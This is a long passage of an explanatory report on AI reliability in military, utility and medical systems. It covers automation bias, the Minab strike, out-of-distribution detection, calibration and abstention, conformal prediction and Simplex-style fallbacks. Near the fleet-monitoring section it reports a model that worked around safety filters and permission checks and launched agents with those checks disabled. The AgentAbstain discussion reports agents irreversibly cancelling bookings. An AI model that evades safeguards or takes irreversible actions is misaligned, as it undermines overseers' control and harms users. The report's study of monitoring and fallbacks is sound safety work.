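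The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriots had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. They shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, but two of the 11 objects they engaged were friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control.

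### The USS *Vincennes*

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members called out that it was descending. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty's report suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of the data had played a major part.

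*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the downing of Flight 655 as a case of algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's correct output, and states that Aegis had identified the plane as a civilian airliner. The official findings are slightly narrower. Aegis held the correct data, but people had to conclude from it that the plane was civilian. An operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport where Flight 655 took off.

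An order to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew acted on a wrong classification. It could not have saved Flight 655, because the *Vincennes* crew overrode correct data.

### An experiment with West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers defer to wrong advice more than civilians do. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians came from nine countries, were 25 or younger, and had some university education.

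Participants saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, labeled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They measured automation bias using the advice labeled as AI in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

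| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same mistake, only when the advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Average score in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested a source was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the survey described the source as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it described the source as still being tested. The public responded almost equally to both descriptions.

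Members of the public scored close to chance in practice, so they had more reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap. But the two groups took the test three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in between.

Kahn and colleagues report nearly equal rates of algorithm aversion for cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%), but these rates are hard to interpret. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the study counted every easy round with AI advice, so the rates seem to include people who kept an answer that already agreed with the advice.

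A 12-minute survey can't show how officers behave when they are exhausted and under fire. The cadets also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which reduces automation bias in some civilian studies. An officer reviewing a machine-made target list, by contrast, sees the machine's answer first. About half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, while a system in service may be right nearly every time. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation errors with consistently accurate systems. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as doing nothing because the system raised no alarm.

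### The school in Minab

Errors of omission may have contributed to one of the deadliest US attacks on civilians in decades. On February 28, 2026, the first morning of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, gives at least 165. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations put the toll at 175 or more, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media's figure of 182 (168 children and 14 adults).

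The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security reports that a fence separated the two between 2013 and 2016, but that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school a military site a decade later. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. Extra reviews add little protection if they all rely on the same outdated record.

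Accounts of AI's role in the school strike differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who said in March that human intelligence work had failed. A fixed site like the school would probably have come from a list that the military had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) notes that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause, but it also describes a preliminary assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

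Later reporting gives AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the internal review. The headline is stronger than the officials' claim, which listed overreliance on AI as one cause along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it had not flagged the school. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

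The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. The public therefore doesn't know whether Maven or Claude selected or ranked the school, or whether anyone approved the strike because no warning had appeared. It also doesn't know whether Central Command used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets in Iran.

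Speed could have contributed even if no model made a mistake. Suppose 10 entries on a list of 1,000 targets are out of date. If shortening the review from hours to minutes reduces the share of these entries it catches from 95% to 50%, the expected number of strikes on wrong sites rises from 0.5 to 5. Cutting the number of reviewers has the same effect. Bloomberg reported that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody in such a role had reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

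On the present evidence, the Minab strike was not a brittle failure of an AI model. A similar error happened in 1999, long before AI targeting, when US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map. A well-designed AI check might have saved the school in Minab, since Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed it. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. It will help most if it draws on recent images and public sources, because rechecking the old database would only repeat the mistake.

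### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements unless they are written into law. A presidential memorandum signed in June repeated this deadline for adopting models. Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum called for reliable and controllable AI but did not assign an office or funding to ensure it.

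A month of testing can find common faults but few rare ones, and evaluators must start over with every new model. The Pentagon has increased the number of companies whose models may run on its most secret networks from one to eight. That gives commanders alternatives if one model fails, but evaluators have more models to test. Kane and Chaudhry support removing old barriers to adoption, but they argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators who don't know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it.

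Officials argue that a slower military may lose. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools let commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Klare reports that officials also value quick retargeting because it keeps Iran from rebuilding what US forces have destroyed. These advantages are real, and delay can get soldiers killed. But the number of targets struck is a poor measure of success. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran, yet the war was still going on in late November. It is also unclear whether AI targeting spares civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia.

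In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon oversees its AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 reported uses across the department. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the central office responsible for safe and trustworthy AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February. Those three people were not checking all 378 uses alone, because individual services do much of the work themselves.

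Coordination between the services had also lapsed. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that GAO found the council meant to provide it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped solve. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staff shortage.

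### How two systems could misread each other

Automated systems on opposing sides could also turn one false alarm into a crisis. No known war has started this way, so concern about this danger is based on reasoning, war games and near misses.

Suppose country A's warning system mistakes a military exercise in country B for preparations to attack. A puts its forces on alert. B's system correctly detects the alert and, because alerts often precede attacks, rates an attack as likely. B moves its missiles out of their bases, and A's system treats the movement as confirming its original warning. Only the first reading was wrong, but each side now has accurate evidence that the other is preparing to fight.

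If each side's system raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the alarms are independent, both systems will raise one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if an alarm on one side raises the chance of an alarm on the other to one in ten, a double alarm will happen about once in 14 years. Testing each system separately would not reveal this danger, because it comes from how the systems respond to each other.

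In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles after mistaking sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had several minutes to decide what to report. He judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND Corporation, 2020) describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game can show how this might happen, but not how likely it is.

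Better AI could also make crises safer. A system that correctly identifies a military exercise can prevent a false alarm, and faster analysis can give leaders more time to think. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not settle how much those people will rely on automated warnings. Governments could require a pause between a warning and any military response, but a country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has a strong reason not to wait.

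## Detecting that a system is outside its competence

An operator who knew that a model was handling its first ice storm, or its first reservoir full of ash, could switch to manual control before the model caused any harm. Engineers have developed several kinds of detector to give that warning. Each scores every case and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold by running the detector on ordinary cases and deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate.

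### Calibration, abstention and coverage

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Abstention means declining to answer or act and passing the case on. A calibrated model can abstain whenever its confidence falls below a level the user has chosen.

Abstaining reduces coverage, the share of cases the system answers. Suppose a diagnostic model handles 1,000 cases. It has high confidence in 700 and gets 7 of them wrong, medium confidence in 200 and gets 20 wrong, and low confidence in 100 and gets 40 wrong.

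| Cases the model answers | Coverage | Errors | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 67 | 6.7% |
| High and medium confidence | 90% | 27 | 3% |
| High confidence only | 70% | 7 | 1% |

The strictest policy has the fewest errors, but it sends 300 cases to doctors, including 240 that the model would have got right.

The best policy depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right gains from answering, on average, if p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means

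p > k / (1 + k).

The threshold is 50% if k is 1 and 99% if k is 99. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is always worthwhile. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that researchers should report abstention rates alongside accuracy, because two models that are both 85% accurate behave differently if one abstains on 5% of questions and the other on 40%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from October 2026, sets k at 1. Its published scores imply that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and about 22% wrong. Carbon would therefore be the safer choice where a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one, even though Fable got more questions right.

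An update can also change how often a model abstains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often than its predecessor on factual questions and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs but also flags 1% of ordinary ones. A million inputs include 100 unfamiliar ones and 999,900 ordinary ones, so the detector raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Spending a minute on each alarm would take 168 hours, and a reviewer who almost never finds a problem is likely to stop looking carefully.

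A second detector can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it is equally accurate and checks only the flagged inputs, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain.

But if an emergency such as an ice storm makes one input in five unfamiliar, the original detector flags about 20% of all inputs, and 96% of its alarms are real. A sudden jump in alarms is therefore much stronger evidence of trouble than any single alarm.

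### Distance from the training data

One kind of detector converts each new input into a list of numbers, often taken from inside the network, and measures its distance from the nearest training examples. Engineers might set the detector to flag any input beyond a distance that only 1% of ordinary inputs exceed.

This method misses failures on inputs that look familiar. If a water utility has no sensor for ash, its readings from an ash-laden reservoir may resemble those from an ordinary wet week. The method also flags unfamiliar inputs that the model would have handled well.

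No detector can work for every possible shift. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proved that detection is impossible under several sets of conditions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that detection can be impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

A finite set of examples can't determine whether a new input that falls between them is normal. Suppose the training data for a pump includes temperatures of 10.1 and 10.3 degrees. A new reading of 10.2 could be normal, or a fault could have produced it, and the training data is consistent with both. More examples make the gaps smaller but don't eliminate them.

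Further assumptions can restore a guarantee. If every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms will become rarer as engineers add examples. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results without requiring this minimum distance, provided that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the probability of one or the other varies smoothly.

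The number of examples needed can still be impractically large. If each sensor has ten distinguishable levels, three sensors have 1,000 combinations of readings and ten sensors have 10 billion. The gap is also an assumption about unseen inputs, so tests on existing data can't confirm it. Practical detectors still do reasonably well on standard tests, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may often have these helpful properties.

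### The model's own confidence

A detector can instead raise an alarm when the model assigns a low probability to its answer or, when asked, reports low confidence. This misses confident mistakes, such as those of Bhatia's puzzle model.

Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that calibration also varies by task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was only 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested how well models answer questions from evidence, it gave nearly all its answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% were right.

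The gap was far larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked the Ultra version of the model to list unsolved problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's estimates of its chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems (10.3%). It often treated a promising first step as a nearly complete proof. Selecting problems this way probably made the model look more overconfident than it was, since it was more likely to list problems whose difficulty it had underestimated.

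The model's estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. Their AUROC was 0.71, meaning that the model had rated a randomly chosen solved problem above a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use such estimates to decide what to try first, but a hospital that used them to decide which answers to leave unchecked would be badly misled.

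Expected calibration error is a common measure of calibration across many answers. It groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), the three best-calibrated of 19 language models were Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5, with median errors of 0.066 to 0.075, or about 7 percentage points.

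*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, while five models did worse than random guessing. Some of those five were reasonably accurate, but their stated confidence was so misleading that they still scored worse than guessing.

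Some newer models are better calibrated. In the portrait study, most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the leading models tested in July were nearly calibrated. But a model that is well calibrated on average can be severely overconfident in rare conditions.

### Errors that a model repeats

Another method is to ask a model the same question several times and raise an alarm if the answers differ too much. It works well when the model is guessing, because guesses tend to vary. Engineers can also compare answers from different models, but this misses mistakes the models share.

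Engineers can also examine the network's internal activity. They record this activity as numbers while the network answers questions with known answers, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether an answer is wrong. An alarm is triggered when the predicted probability of error reaches a chosen level. A probe misses errors whose internal activity resembles that of correct answers.

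Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model makes every time it answers the same question. Whenever a model got a trivia or science question wrong, they sampled 15 more answers. If all 15 meant the same as the original, they classed the error as consistent. They then tested how well different detectors distinguished wrong answers from right ones. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and two sets of questions.

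| Detector | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's rating of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Disagreement among repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

When a model made the same mistake every time it was asked a question, checking whether its answers disagreed was about as good as chance at detecting the error. It was sometimes worse than chance, because a model's correct answers can vary more than a mistake it always repeats.

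Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors, and asking again would not reveal them.

A second model helped because the two models rarely made the same consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong, a larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. These models date from 2024. More capable models tend to make more similar errors, so a second model may help less today.

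Probes also work less well on unfamiliar material. At detecting one Llama model's consistent errors on science questions, a probe trained on the same question set scored 0.79, while one trained on trivia scored 0.73. Using a probe also requires access to the network's internal numbers, which a hospital that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

A model's internal activity can contain warning signs that are missing from its answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models can represent internally that a problem is unsolvable and still answer it.

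### Whether reasoning models abstain better

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which write out a series of steps before answering, often notice when they lack the necessary information but answer anyway. The benchmark contains over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. For example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

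Extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24% in two models, compared with the models they were built from. These models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave definite final answers. In a separate series of models, abstention also fell after training that rewarded answers a computer could verify as correct. Such training may encourage guessing if it gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

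Two studies from 2026 found that AI models often proceed when they should abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) found that small and medium-sized reasoning models abstained less reliably than people. The models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued reasoning. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested instructions for robots and found that GPT 5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning effort. Across all six models tested, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to several objects.

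Reasoning doesn't always make models worse at judging their limits. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) gave models conflicting evidence from different media, and step-by-step reasoning improved decisions about when to abstain in eight of ten models. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high one.

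Training can also reverse much of the damage. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping once they had established whether information was missing. Abstention performance rose by an average of 14.7%, and the written reasoning became 44% shorter. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) describes changing when a model abstains by training it on a single example. The model learns to behave without a reminder as it already does when reminded that abstaining is allowed.

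Abstaining at the right moment is harder for agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, one task has a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, so an agent that always acts or always refuses cannot get both tasks right.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models tested, handling both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and abstained on 59.1% of those they should have declined. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but abstained less reliably. The study doesn't include the leading models of late 2026.

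Many of the failures came after the agent had received a clear warning. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures to abstain occurred after a tool had returned the relevant information. In another task, seven models irreversibly cancelled a flight booking before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a range or a list that contains the right answer at a guaranteed rate. Suppose a utility has 99 past forecasts of how much disinfectant its water would use up, along with the true amounts. Engineers sort the errors by size and find that the 90th smallest is 0.3 milligrams per litre. They then report each new forecast as a range of plus or minus 0.3 milligrams per litre.

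If the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So there is a 90% chance that its error is among the 90 smallest, in which case the true amount lies within the range. For a diagnosis, the method produces a list of possible diseases, and the system can abstain if the list contains more than one.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce wide ranges or long lists. But the guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. Ash in the reservoir would break this condition. If the ash made the new errors larger than nearly all the old ones, they would cluster at the top of the ranking, and the ranges would miss the true amount much more than 10% of the time.

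Even without a shift, the guarantee applies only on average. The ranges could be wrong in every case of a type that makes up 10% of the total and right in all the others. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in how common each diagnosis is can therefore break the guarantee.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested the method on prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Predictions were supposed to include the right answer in 90% of cases, but the actual share ranged from 12% to 100%. A version that adjusts as results come in restored the average share under severe distribution shift, but its predictions became much less informative.

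Engineers can also restore the guarantee by collecting new cases that represent the changed conditions and repeating the calculation. If they know or can estimate how conditions have changed, they can instead give more weight to old cases that are common under the new conditions, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes. For changes over time, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) describes a modified method that stayed close to its 90% target as the data drifted. But a utility that has never recorded ash has no relevant cases to reweight, so these repairs offer little protection when the first ash arrives.

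### Monitoring a whole fleet

Organisations can also look for drift, a change in the overall pattern of inputs. One common test trains a classifier to distinguish recent inputs from older ones. If the classifier does better than chance, the inputs have changed. In the COVID-19 study, such tests flagged every shift, both when conformal prediction still worked and when it had failed badly. A drift alarm therefore doesn't prove that the model is failing, but it is a reason to check outcomes.

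Pooled data can reveal a pattern that no single operator could see. Suppose a hundred utilities each average two unexplained low chlorine readings a month, and a faulty model update raises that average to three. Each utility would have three or more in about a third of normal months, so three would not seem unusual. If the readings are independent, the total across all the utilities would usually be between about 172 and 228 in a normal month. After the update, it would rise to about 300.

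Local monitoring is still necessary. If one utility's count jumps from 2 to 12, the pooled total rises only from 200 to 210, but the utility's own staff should notice. A rise across utilities can also have a harmless cause, such as a batch of faulty meters, so someone has to investigate it.

Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, the model had worked around safety filters, broken permission checks, or started other agents with such checks turned off. The model did these things to try to complete the user's task. Most individual users would not notice behaviour this rare.

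Often no single organisation has all the information needed to tell that a system is outside its competence. A developer that runs its model on its own servers may see every recommended dose but not the chlorine levels that followed, and each utility knows only its own results. Shared incident reports can combine this information if they record the model version, input, conditions and outcome. Five reports of low chlorine after wildfires, all involving the same model, would suggest a shared cause that none of the utilities could have established alone.

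Reports of near misses are especially useful because they can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report such events confidentially to NASA since 1976. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that documented AI incidents are increasing. People are also using AI systems more, so the increase doesn't establish that the systems are becoming less reliable. To calculate a failure rate, investigators would need to know how many decisions the systems made as well as how many went wrong.

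## Fallbacks: safe stops, simpler controllers and human takeover

An alarm prevents harm only if something safer can take over in time. That fallback may be an automatic stop, a simpler program, an earlier version of the software or a person.

### The Simplex design

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex. It lets engineers use control software that they can't prove safe by pairing it with a much simpler controller that they can. It works in four steps:

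1. The capable but unproven controller, which could be an AI model, proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts where the action would leave the system and checks whether the simple controller could still keep it safe from there.
3. If so, the monitor lets the action through.
4. If not, the monitor blocks the action and the simple controller takes over.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains that the monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest. It doesn't need to judge whether the proposed action is a good one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses rules Boeing developed for the 747, which pilots had relied on for over 25 years. The new software should keep the plane within the conditions that the old rules can handle.

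Engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the proof of safety doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. This is a large advantage with AI models that developers replace every few months.

The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the plane dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another plane shouted three times over the radio for the student to pull up. During the third call, an automatic system detected an imminent crash, levelled the wings and pulled the plane out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

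### Setting the switching point

An accident can become unavoidable before a system has broken any safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback while the brakes can still stop the car.

If a car travels at speed v, its brakes take t seconds to respond and they then slow it at a constant rate a, the distance it needs to stop is

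d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 20 metres per second, the car travels 10 metres during a half-second delay and another 40 while braking at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres before the next check. The monitor has to switch at 52 metres, or earlier if the AI could be accelerating. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set this margin, based on the time between checks and how fast the system's state can change.

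The table repeats the calculation for other speeds and for a wet road, where the brakes work half as well.

| Speed | Switching distance, dry road | Switching distance, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 16 m | 26 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 52 m | 92 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 108 m | 198 m |

If engineers set the monitor for dry roads, a car travelling at 72 km/h on a wet road could still hit the wall at about 51 km/h. A distribution shift can therefore cause the fallback to fail as well as the AI. Engineers could set the monitor for wet roads instead, but the car would then brake too early on dry days, and its owner might be tempted to turn the monitor off.

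Proving the simple backup controller safe in advance can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. The backup controller keeps producing escape plans, and the monitor checks each one and saves the latest that passes. If a new plan fails the check, the system can carry out the saved one.

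The monitor and backup also need to keep running when the AI's software crashes. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the guarantee no longer holds if a fault in a shared operating system stops either of them. Sha suggests putting the simple controller on its own chip. Such additions cost money and can themselves fail, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job.

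### Why open-ended language tasks are harder

Simplex suits physical control because engineers can usually define the outcome to avoid, such as a collision, and use the laws of motion to predict it. Vehicles also take time to reach a dangerous state, which leaves time to intervene. An AI agent, by contrast, can do harm in a single step, such as by emailing a patient's records to the wrong person.

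Defining a bad outcome is also much harder for language. A program can check that a letter to a patient mentions the right drug, but it can't reliably check that the advice is sound. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes full verification of general-purpose models as a remote prospect and, for many open-ended tasks, "difficult even to specify". *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that designers can't list all the ways an AI agent might fail. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting methods like Simplex to such agents an open question.

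The design can still work for software tasks whose results are easy to check. Sha describes a fast sorting program that nobody has proved correct. A simple checker tests whether its output is in order and contains all the original items. If the output fails the check or arrives too late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. An AI model could replace the fast program without weakening the guarantee of a correctly sorted list, but no such checker exists for most advice.

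Engineers can also use only part of the Simplex design. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a language model proposes actions for an industrial plant and a separate program checks whether each one is admissible, but this setup lacks Simplex's formal guarantees. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a safe halt, in which an agent faced with missing data or conflicting evidence takes no action, briefly explains why and refers the case to a person. This is a good fallback if the task can wait.

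### When stopping is not safe

A safe state is a condition in which a system can stop without causing harm. A car can usually reach one by parking. An ordinary aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest its backup controller could fly it in a safe circle, which works until the fuel runs low. Hospitals and power grids have to keep at least part of their service running.

| System | Possible fallback | What limits it |
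|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Pull over and park | Stopped cars can block traffic and ambulances |
| Aircraft | Fly a simple, safe path and land | Fuel and weather |
| Hospital | Use paper records, postpone routine operations and divert ambulances | Staff, and space at other hospitals |
| Power grid | Cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied | How long those customers can manage without power |

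Texas used the last of these in February 2021, when extreme cold disabled many of its power plants. The grid operator ordered utilities to cut off customers before the power shortage could shut down the remaining plants. The cuts kept the grid running, but the operator later said it had been 4 minutes and 37 seconds from a total collapse that could have lasted weeks. Utilities had planned to rotate the cuts among customers, but the shortage was so large that many could not, and some households had no power for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

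Some services can continue without computers. In December 2015, attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. A water utility whose chemists have left would struggle to set chemical doses by hand, even with clear written instructions.

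### Limits on speed and authority

Operators can restrict an AI system before anything goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues separate the system's capability from its authority, letting it propose anything but act only while the conditions for relying on it hold.

Suppose a water utility's disinfectant dose is safe within 30% of its usual level, and the controls let the AI model change the dose by at most 5% of that level an hour. Starting from the usual dose, a faulty model would take at least six hours to move it out of the safe range. A chemist who checked every four hours could catch the error in time.

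The same limit would slow a correct response. If ash entered the reservoir and the water suddenly needed 30% more disinfectant, the model would take six hours to reach the right dose. The utility could solve this by letting a chemist override the limit, provided one is on duty.

Slowing a machine down also makes it easier to stop. On a dry road, halving a car's speed from 72 to 36 km/h cuts its stopping distance from 52 metres to 16. Trading halts similarly give people time to intervene in a falling market.

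### Undoing actions and restoring earlier versions

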